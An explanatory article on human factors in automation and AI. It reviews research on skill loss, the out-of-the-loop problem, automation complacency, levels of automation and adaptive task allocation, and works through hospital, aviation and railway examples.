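# Keeping people skilled, alert and resilient when they work alongside automation and AI

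## What automation leaves people to do, and why they get worse at it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. It seldom removes people altogether. Pilots still sit in aircraft that can hold an altitude and land by themselves, and programmers still approve code that an AI system wrote. An operator, in the broad sense, is anyone who has to supervise automation, correct it or take over from it. Specialists in human factors, who study how people and equipment work together, have warned since the early 1980s that operators tend to get worse at these duties as the automation does more of the work.

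Before a chemical plant is automated, its operator spends the shift adjusting valves and heaters to keep temperatures, pressures and flows on target. The operator sees the effect of each adjustment, and so learns how the plant behaves and keeps track of its current state. After automation, a computer makes the adjustments while the operator watches screens, answers alarms and fills in a log. Occasionally the automation stops, makes an error or meets a case that its designers did not plan for. Each of these is an automation failure, and the return of the task to the operator is a takeover. The operator then needs the old skills at short notice, perhaps after months of hardly using them.

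### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this arrangement goes wrong in *Ironies of Automation*, published four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, by the retired accident investigator Barry Strauch (2017), recounts that investigators found operator errors had contributed to the accident, and that managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge argued that removing operators would make matters worse. She reasoned from earlier studies of plant operators, pilots and human memory, and reported no new experiment.

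She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator also has to deal with the results of the designer's own mistakes. The operator's remaining duties are usually to check that the automation is working and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

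Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Earlier studies compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and brought the output smoothly and quickly to its new value, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Much of the difference lies in judging how large a correction to make and when, and this judgement fades without use. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may therefore control the process like a novice after taking over. They have to make a change and wait for its effect, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction. Fixing misjudged corrections adds to their workload. People mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need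 more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Finding the fault requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge asked readers to think of a subject they had passed an exam in at school and never thought about since. People also build this knowledge by acting on a process and seeing what happens. Without practical exercises, they will understand or remember little from classroom instruction.

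Even a well-practised expert needs a picture of what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge described this picture as the operator's predictions, decisions and plans for what to do next. It takes time to form, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately after a failure doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with very little information.

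People are bad at monitoring, though it looks like the easier duty. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a 1987 crash at Detroit, in which the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning of this error and did not check by hand. The warning system failed, and only one person on board survived.

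Automation can also hide a growing fault. A controller that corrects for every small deviation keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure. The pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot failed too, and the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

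If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, its operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Yet the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

Bainbridge ended her discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. Operators get plenty of experience in controlling a plant and thinking about it when alarms are frequent, but almost none when the plant rarely needs them.

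Bainbridge also argued that an operator who lacks the skill to take over has a job that is "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities needed to handle that responsibility. Skill is also a large part of a worker's status, both inside and outside the workplace. Workers whose job has been reduced to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer supports. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

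She relied on a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues for her points about health. Operators reported less stress and better health when the process was complex, when information about it was coherent, and when it was easy to control, either by hand or through adequate automation. They reported more stress and poorer health when the process moved fast and when they often had to take actions that they could not make directly on their interface. These are correlations between features of the control system and operators' own reports, so they do not show what caused what. Still, the link between complexity and better health gives no support to leaving operators as little as possible to think about. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), which applies lessons from aviation to AI assistants, similarly argues that people who lose the chance to exercise their skills may suffer in well-being,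 mood and creativity.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Later researchers called these difficulties the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who controls a process observes its state, decides, acts and observes the result, in a continuing loop. Automation takes over some or all of that loop, and operators who have been supervising it detect failures later and handle them worse than operators who have been doing the task. The problem's three components are attention, situation awareness and skill.

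Attention suffers in two ways. People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. They can also become complacent, which means they check the automation less often than its reliability warrants. Complacency grows when a system has worked well for a long time, and an operator can be complacent without being tired. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites a simulator study in which pilots who had more automation, and no need to interact with it, thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead.

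The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perception of a system's current state, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, used the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali in Colombia to show how awareness can fail in part. The crew typed the letter R into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R meant a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They corrected the heading, but the aircraft was still descending. The pilots had perceived their altitude, but nothing suggests that they comprehended how close the ground was.

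Loss of skill is the third component and the slowest to appear. Endsley divides the whole problem into two parts, loss of skill and loss of awareness, and counts lapses of attention among the causes of lost awareness. Separating the three is useful because they need different remedies. An alarm can bring back an operator's attention in a second, but it does not show what has happened over the past hour or make up for a lack of practice.

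Experiments have tested the first two components most directly. In early work that Strauch describes, Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. Endsley and Esin Kiris later studied the role of awareness by giving people a decision-making task under increasing levels of automation and measuring their performance, situation awareness and mental workload (*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, 1995). Gouraud and colleagues cite the study as evidence that operators who are out of the loop become less responsive. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws on this study and later work to attribute low awareness to poor monitoring, poor feedback from the machine, and people's lower engagement when the automation does more. Lower engagement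 matters for design because it implies that an operator can look at the right screen and still understand less than someone who is making the decisions.

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, on 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre, and the students earned points for removing them and lost points for those that got through. There were always too many to clear, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed back control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when the computer also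 helped to devise the strategy, and they let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand. The levels ranked differently on recovery from failures. In her 2000 talk, Endsley reported that people recovered most slowly when the system had let them queue up tasks in advance, which put them furthest out of the loop.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar pattern in a simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory. The study compared four arrangements, from manual to fully automatic, for mixing and distributing a chemical. More automation gave better results in normal running, but poorer awareness and results after a fault. Manual control was steadier and gave better results than full automation when the automation failed.

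Both simulations were simple enough for people without professional training to operate, and their trials lasted only minutes, too short to show a skill fading over months or years. They do show that the out-of-the-loop problem can arise well before any skill has time to fade. Accident records suggest that professionals have the problem too. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a review of major airlines' accidents from 1972 to 2013, which found 26 linked to automation whose behaviour the pilots had struggled to understand. That count does not measure how many accidents automation prevented. Endsley concludes more generally that the more automation is added, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over, a problem she calls the automation conundrum.

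The conundrum probably applies to AI as well, and AI adds further difficulties. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* points out that even developers may not know which features of a situation a learning system relies on, and that the system can change after its users have learned how it behaves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Agents ask their users to approve one action after another, and over time the users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Their job resembles that of the plant operator in front of the screens, though this is a position paper and it calls the evidence on agents "emerging".

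### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Bainbridge applied the word to the job, from which automation can remove the skilled work immediately. The worker's own ability declines more slowly, and this delay can make a new system look safer than it is. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

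Those later operators have a different problem, because they never learned the skill in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a task with an AI agent from the start may also never develop the foundations that expertise requires. An employer can detect deskilling by testing the same experienced people before and after automation arrives, and some practice may bring the skill back. Newcomers have no earlier score to compare against, so a manager who looks only for decline will miss the problem. They need full initial training, including time spent doing the task without the machine. How much skill experienced workers lose is a question for field studies.

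### Skill, confidence and psychological resilience

Psychological resilience is a person's ability to keep functioning under strain, or to recover afterwards. The strain may be a long spell of dull but responsible work, or the shock of a sudden automation failure. Engineers also use the word for equipment and organisations. A technical system is resilient if it keeps working through a fault or recovers from it, for instance because it has a spare pump or a second power supply. One kind of resilience does not guarantee the other. The operator of a plant with many backups may rarely have to step in, and so will be out of practice when the backups fail. Even a calm and capable operator can do little in a plant without manual controls.

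Bainbridge noted that skilled operators are confident because they know they can take over adequately if they have to. This confidence makes the responsibility easier to bear. It should also make operators readier to step in, which gives them more practice. An operator who doubts the outcome of stepping in has reason to leave the automation running, and the skill fades further. Bainbridge also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time but are less effective under time pressure. When the automation fails, well-rehearsed manual responses can steady the process long enough for the operator to think.

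Confidence is a poor guide when it isn't backed by skill. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Reassuring operators, or teaching them to stay calm, could therefore raise their confidence without making them more competent. Practice that shows them how well they perform addresses both confidence and competence. None of these studies measured skill, confidence and resilience together, so the idea that they rise and fall together is an inference from the separate links between them.

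### What human-centred design asks for

Human-centred design starts from what people need to do their part well. The usual alternative, as Kaber and Endsley describe it, is to give the computer everything it can do and leave the person the rest, often to employ fewer people. This assumes a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the other parts, an assumption researchers call the substitution myth.

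A design standard from the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, states the principle as two rules: the user must be in control of the system, and designers should automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, situation awareness or own performance of the task. Few systems that run unattended for hours could fully meet the second rule, so it is most useful as a requirement that designers find out what operators would lose under a proposed system and make up for it. For AI, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* recommends systems that show what they perceive, what they are about to do and how reliable they are in the present situation. When these systems hand back control, they should allow people time to rebuild their awareness. The paper also recommends training that maintains people's skills in working without the AI, and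 testing the person and the AI together in realistic conditions before anyone relies on them where safety is at stake.

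## Choosing what to automate and what to leave to people

Designers can usually choose how much of a task to automate. For an intensive-care patient who needs insulin to keep blood sugar within a safe range, a hospital could buy a sensor that only reports the blood sugar, a device that also works out the dose, or one that gives the insulin as well. Each option leaves the nurse with a different job and different skills to maintain.

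Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give a widely used way to describe these options. They suggest that designers judge a proposed system mainly by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by factors such as its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

### Four stages, and how much authority at each

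The model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the insulin example, a sensor measures the patient's blood sugar. Software uses the past few hours' readings to forecast that the level will fall too low by three o'clock. It then selects a lower rate of insulin, and a pump reduces the flow.

The machine can have more or less authority at each stage. At the first, it may collect readings, sort them by priority, or filter them so that the nurse no longer sees the full set. At the second, it may extend a trend line or combine many measurements into a single score. At the third, the choice of action, its authority grows as it leaves the nurse fewer alternatives. It might list several possible rates, recommend one, apply that rate unless the nurse objects within a minute, or apply it without the nurse's input. At the last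 stage, its authority depends on how much of the physical work it does.

A designer can set these levels separately. A device could make its forecast without help and still leave the dose entirely to the nurse. The degree of automation rises when the machine gains authority at any stage or takes on a later stage. Some pairs of systems have no clear order, though, because there is no common scale for comparing, for example, full authority over the forecast with a little authority over both the forecast and the dose.

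### The lumberjack effect

Many human-factors researchers expect a higher degree of automation (DOA) to bring better results while the machine works and worse results when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe their 2014 meta-analysis, which tested this idea using 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

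| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first result is the most certain and the workload result the least. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose sharply in two and showed no relation to automation in four.

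Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, and again by result. They treated two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 when every step up in automation goes with a higher score, −1 when every step goes with a lower one, and about 0 when there is no consistent pattern. The figures in the table are averages of these taus.

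This method records the direction of an effect but not its size, so a one-second delay and a one-minute delay count equally if both are statistically significant. A small experiment may also miss a real effect, which then enters the average as a tie. The figure of −0.34 is therefore a reason to expect trouble after a failure, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how much worse its nurses would cope with a broken pump.

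The team also looked separately at six experiments whose aids either analysed information or selected an action. In this group, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. They suggested that people who choose their own actions stay aware of what is going on. By this reasoning, a nurse who receives only a forecast will be better prepared to take over than one who receives a recommended dose.

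The evidence for that exact boundary is weaker than the correlation of −0.90 makes it look, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown. In one of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to deal with faults in a space capsule's simulated life-support system. A quarter of the students worked entirely by hand. The others each had one of three aids. The first named the fault, the second also listed the right steps, and the third carried out those steps once the student agreed.

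While the aids worked, almost all the diagnoses by students who had one were correct, compared with 91% for students without an aid. Everyone then worked by hand, without the aids. Students whose aid had named the fault or listed the steps controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, presumably because they had practised. Students whose aid had carried out the steps did slightly worse than at the start. The difference was small, and it appeared between aids that advised and aids that acted, one stage later than the boundary in the meta-analysis.

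Manzey and colleagues also had each aid make one wrong diagnosis. Although the experimenters had warned students to check, between 36% and 50% of each aided group followed it, with no significant difference between the aids. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Following a machine's wrong advice is one form of automation bias; the other is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. An aid that stops at analysis can therefore still mislead people.

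The evidence for this boundary is stronger for cases where the machine's advice is wrong. In a study of airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, one aid told pilots where ice was forming on the aircraft and another also told them how to respond. When the information was wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none, and those whose aid recommended a response did worst. Leaving some of the decisions and some of the work to people who may have to take over is a sensible default, though it will not protect them from every kind of failure.

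### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that these findings apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students, and one of those four had given military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the correlations from the four were zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether the ranking method could support conclusions about the effects of automation. That doubt applies to the zeros too, since small experiments may have missed some effects.

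*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. The experimenters compared four degrees of automation, starting with manual operation. The crews' situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, but the experimenters found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

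Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when an aid stops working or gives bad advice. The crews had to deal with a valve that failed to close in the plant's pressure relief system, but their computerised procedures kept working throughout. A working aid might well help people to manage a plant fault.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. They noted that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It measured awareness by asking crews which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens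 and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning had expected criticism of their awareness measure and defended it in a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, by saying that it had worked well in another experiment in the same laboratory. The gain in awareness was also statistically borderline (p = 0.05), while the unfavourable ratings were clearer. After the reply from Wickens and colleagues, they used three aviation events in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) to argue that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. The insulin example shows why the definition is hard to settle. If a faulty sensor reads too high, the pump will give too much insulin. The software and the pump both work as designed, but a nurse would reasonably call that a failure of the automation.

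The nuclear study is evidence that automated procedures need not harm a crew's response when the plant fails but the aid keeps working. It doesn't show what the same crews would do if the aid left out a step. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for test results from both situations.

Jamieson and Skraaning also object to automation levels on practical grounds. Several airlines started with rigid written definitions of the levels, then dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in many combinations. When the two researchers tried to classify six nuclear scenarios by the activity of the automatic devices, they could get almost any answer depending on which reasonable formula they used. It is safer to write down what the machine does at each stage of each task than to give a whole workplace a single level.

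Professionals gain from automation in routine work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience in a large London signal box, on a training simulator. The signallers used three systems with different levels of automation, all of which are used in British signal boxes. At the low level, they set every train's route by hand. At the medium level, the computer sent trains along fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. At the high level, it set routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station.

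| Level of automation | Punctuality score (%) | Average workload (1 to 9) | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Medium | 82 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| High | 85 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Punctuality was better with both automated systems than with manual control, but did not differ significantly between the two systems, and two signallers did best at the medium level. When the platform closed, workload rose most steeply at the high level of automation, though it stayed lower than at the other levels. Balfe and colleagues suggest that it rose because the signallers suddenly had to become involved again and rebuild their awareness. The experimenters did not measure awareness, and the simulator gave only one punctuality score for the whole session, so the study can't show how well the signallers did after the closure. It also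 did not test what happens when the automation breaks down. The results are a reason to price the medium option, which gave most of the benefit and may cost less.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once, on almost any subject, for people with no training in its use. Researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators doing a limited task, so Pak and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the effect is weaker, stronger or different in kind for untrained users of generative AI.

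### When more automation pays

Even without a precise forecast, a manager can work out how rare failures have to be. Suppose the hospital is comparing a device that recommends an insulin rate with one that applies the rate itself. Let *g* be what the hospital gains from the more automated device in each normal case. Let *L* be the extra loss in each failure, over and above what a failure would have cost with the device that only recommends. Both must be in the same unit, such as money or a score for harm to patients. If *p* is the proportion of cases in which the automation fails, the average gain per case is

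(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

This is above zero only when *p* is below *g* / (*g* + *L*). With *g* = 2 and *L* = 1,998, the break-even rate is 2 / 2,000, or one failure in 1,000 cases. The hospital gains an average of 1 unit per case if the device fails once in 2,000 cases, and loses an average of 2 units per case if it fails once in 500.

At the break-even rate, staff see 999 good cases for every bad one. Their everyday experience will be excellent whether or not the device is worth having, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it is. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need to test the device on about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure, assuming that failures are independent.

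*L* can also change after the purchase. If nurses get out of practice and the loss from each failure doubles, the break-even rate falls to about one in 2,000, and a device that was worth using may no longer be. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the value of practice. Suppose the device fails once in 1,000 cases and regular drills would halve the extra loss, from 1,998 to 999. The drills would save about 1 unit per case on average, so they are worth having if they cost less than that per case.

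The estimates behind this calculation are rough, so a manager should repeat it with pessimistic ones. When a single failure could kill many people, the average outcome is the wrong test, and the organisation should first decide the worst outcome it will accept and rule out any design that could lead to a worse one.

### Deciding which skills to keep

An organisation cannot keep every skill its machines replace, because practice takes time and money. It can decide which to keep by asking three questions about each task it automates.

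Whether a person is the fallback for an automated task should be judged by what would really happen in a failure, because a manual may name someone who could not do the job. If the automation stops at two in the morning, someone has to do the task, or a second machine does it, or it goes undone. People who check the automation's work also need skill. A nurse who must approve each dose needs to be able to recognise a bad one, even if somebody else would take over the treatment.

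Who needs a skill depends on how quickly someone must use it. If they have seconds or minutes, whoever is on duty must have the skill and have rehearsed it. If they have an hour, one skilled person per shift may be enough. If they have a day, the organisation can call in a specialist or let someone work from written instructions.

The choice also depends on whether the system can stop safely instead of relying on a person to take over. A train can usually wait at a signal, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Many systems can stop safely only for a while. When an insulin pump stops, most patients come to no immediate harm, but their blood sugar rises over the following hours. The organisation should know how much time stopping gives a skilled person to arrive. Somebody or something must also detect that the system needs to stop, so people often have to keep the skill of recognising a failure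 even after they have lost the skill of doing the task.

The table applies these questions to the insulin device. It illustrates the method and is not clinical guidance.

| Skill | Is a person the fallback? | Time to act | Does stopping the device solve the problem? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising and treating dangerously low blood sugar | Yes | Minutes | No, because insulin already in the body keeps working | Every nurse on the ward keeps it |
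| Setting an insulin rate by hand | Yes | About an hour | For a short time | At least one person on each shift keeps it |
| Forecasting blood sugar from a paper chart | Only in a long outage | A day | Yes, if nurses measure more often | A few specialists keep it |
| Adding up each day's insulin by hand | No, a second computer holds the record | None | Yes | The ward lets it go |

When the answers leave room for doubt, the organisation can use the break-even sum to compare the cost of practice with the losses it would prevent. Skills are easily lost by accident and can be very hard to recover. The organisation should lean towards keeping a skill that only a few people still have, because there may be no one to teach it once they retire.

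### The case for letting a skill go

Besides requiring practice, keeping a person involved can make a good machine's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

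The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54 of a standard deviation. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both by 0.46. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
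| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are worse at it than the machine overrule it in the wrong cases. On the hotel reviews, human involvement led to about 40 fewer correct answers in every 1,000.

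Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People paired with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 after the researchers removed eight outlying experiments.

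Pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work between them. The researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it fits the earlier result, because a person who is worse than the machine at a whole task may be better at one part of it. A designer can give them that part instead of a veto over all of the machine's work.

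These findings weaken the case for having people approve every decision of a machine that is better than they are, but they don't show that nobody needs the skill. The experiments compared average performance on tasks that the AI could do alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't cover whether people retain their skills. The findings therefore bear on the gain in normal cases in the break-even sum, but not on the loss when the machine fails. A hospital might reasonably let the machine set routine doses without approval and still train nurses to treat a patient when it fails.

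Pretending that people still have a skill is worse than openly giving it up. If a safety plan relies on someone who can no longer do the task, the organisation may not build a backup machine or a safe way to stop. As Bainbridge warned, that person is also left responsible for something they can't do. An organisation that admits the skill has gone has to provide one of those alternatives before an emergency.

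Railways automated one of their most important safety checks in the 1800s, with a mechanism called an interlocking that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. It operated at all three levels of automation in the study of London signallers, including the one labelled manual. The check follows fixed rules, and trains can usually wait if the equipment fails. Deciding which of two late trains should go first through a junction is harder to automate completely, because the automatic system's rules do not cover every disruption and the signaller still has to handle the rest.

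## Keeping operators attentive while the automation works

Suppose a reviewer approves 50 actions a day for an automated system that makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions. The reviewer will see a serious error about once in 200 working days. If the errors occur independently, about a third of reviewers will see none in a 220-day working year. Careful checking takes time every day and hardly ever finds anything, so even a conscientious person has reason to check less carefully.

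Attention also falls over much shorter periods, and this vigilance decrement seems to have several causes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, use signal detection theory to separate two of them. People may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared the first and last parts of a visual monitoring task done by 99 young adults. It found evidence for both causes and for a third, lapses of attention. A clearer display should help people tell signals from the background, and a break should help with lapses. Demanding stronger evidence is partly sensible when failures are rare, because most suspicions turn out to be false alarms. A manager who wants people to report weak suspicions therefore has to accept the false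 alarms without complaint.

### Experiments on complacency

Complacency depends on how the automation behaves and on what else the operator has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in 40 people using a simple flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored the engine gauges for faults. Participants were supposed to catch any fault the computer missed.

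*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the experiment in more detail. It had 24 participants, and the gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. The computer consistently caught 14 of the 16 faults for one group and 9 for another. For the other participants, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable.

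In the first ten minutes, people did about equally well whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. After that, people in the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth ten-minute block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

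When the computer's reliability was constant, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes. That left people two faults to catch in one group and seven in the other, so frequent failures did not keep them alert when the failure rate was steady. The groups were small enough to hide a modest difference. Even the better computer failed far more often than most automation used at work, and Parasuraman and colleagues could only suggest that the same problem would appear at 99% reliability.

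People who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to come from competition for attention, as people with several jobs neglect the one the machine appears to be doing. An employer who asks staff to supervise a machine alongside their own work creates the same competition. Removing the other work may not be enough where failures are rare, because the vigilance decrement also affects people with only one thing to watch. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that experts become complacent too, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

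Giving the task back to the operator for a while is a safer way to vary their experience than making the machine less reliable. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions on a similar simulation. Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes before the computer took over again. In a second group, only people whose detection rate was below a set standard switched to manual monitoring, and a control group worked with the automation throughout. The first two groups detected significantly more failures after the manual period than before it. At most 40 minutes of the experiment remained by then, so it does not show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

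### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Tasks can be reassigned between the operator and the automation during work in two main ways. In adaptive automation the system reassigns them, and in adaptable automation the operator does. How well either approach works depends heavily on what triggers the change.

| Trigger for the change | Example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event | A fault returns a task to the operator | A person is in control for critical decisions | The system must detect the event |
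| The operator's state | Heart-rate or eye measurements suggest overload | Help can arrive before performance falls | Sensors can misjudge the person's state |
| The operator's performance | The operator misses several signals | Help goes to the people who need it | Operators may experience it as a reprimand |
| A timetable | Ten minutes of manual work every hour | Operators can prepare for it | It may come at a bad moment |
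| The operator's choice | A pilot switches off the autopilot | The change surprises nobody | Complacent operators have little reason to make it |

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable systems with fixed automation or manual work. With adaptive or adaptable systems, performance was about 0.35 standard deviations better, failure handling and awareness together were about 0.30 better, and workload was about 0.50 lower. The gains were largest when the operator's state triggered the changes in the system, and smallest and least consistent when performance triggered them. These figures are rough, because the paper gives approximate averages and combines two different comparisons. Only two of the studies tested how well people worked by hand afterwards, with mixed results, so operators may still need separate practice to preserve their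 skills.

Johnson also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress were more active and more confident when they could change the automation themselves. Automation triggered by a drop in performance sometimes increased their workload, fatigue and anxiety. According to other studies in the review, people may fail to take over if the automation changes unexpectedly. An adaptive system should therefore show whether the operator or the automation is handling each task and why that has changed, and let the operator reverse the change quickly.

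Switching often between manual and automated control need not disrupt the work. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults alternated between ten-minute periods with and without automation of one task. They did some of their other tasks better while the computer handled that one, though the advantage shrank with practice, and they showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual control. But they reported only 25% to 50% of the small deviations that the experimenters had put into the automated task.

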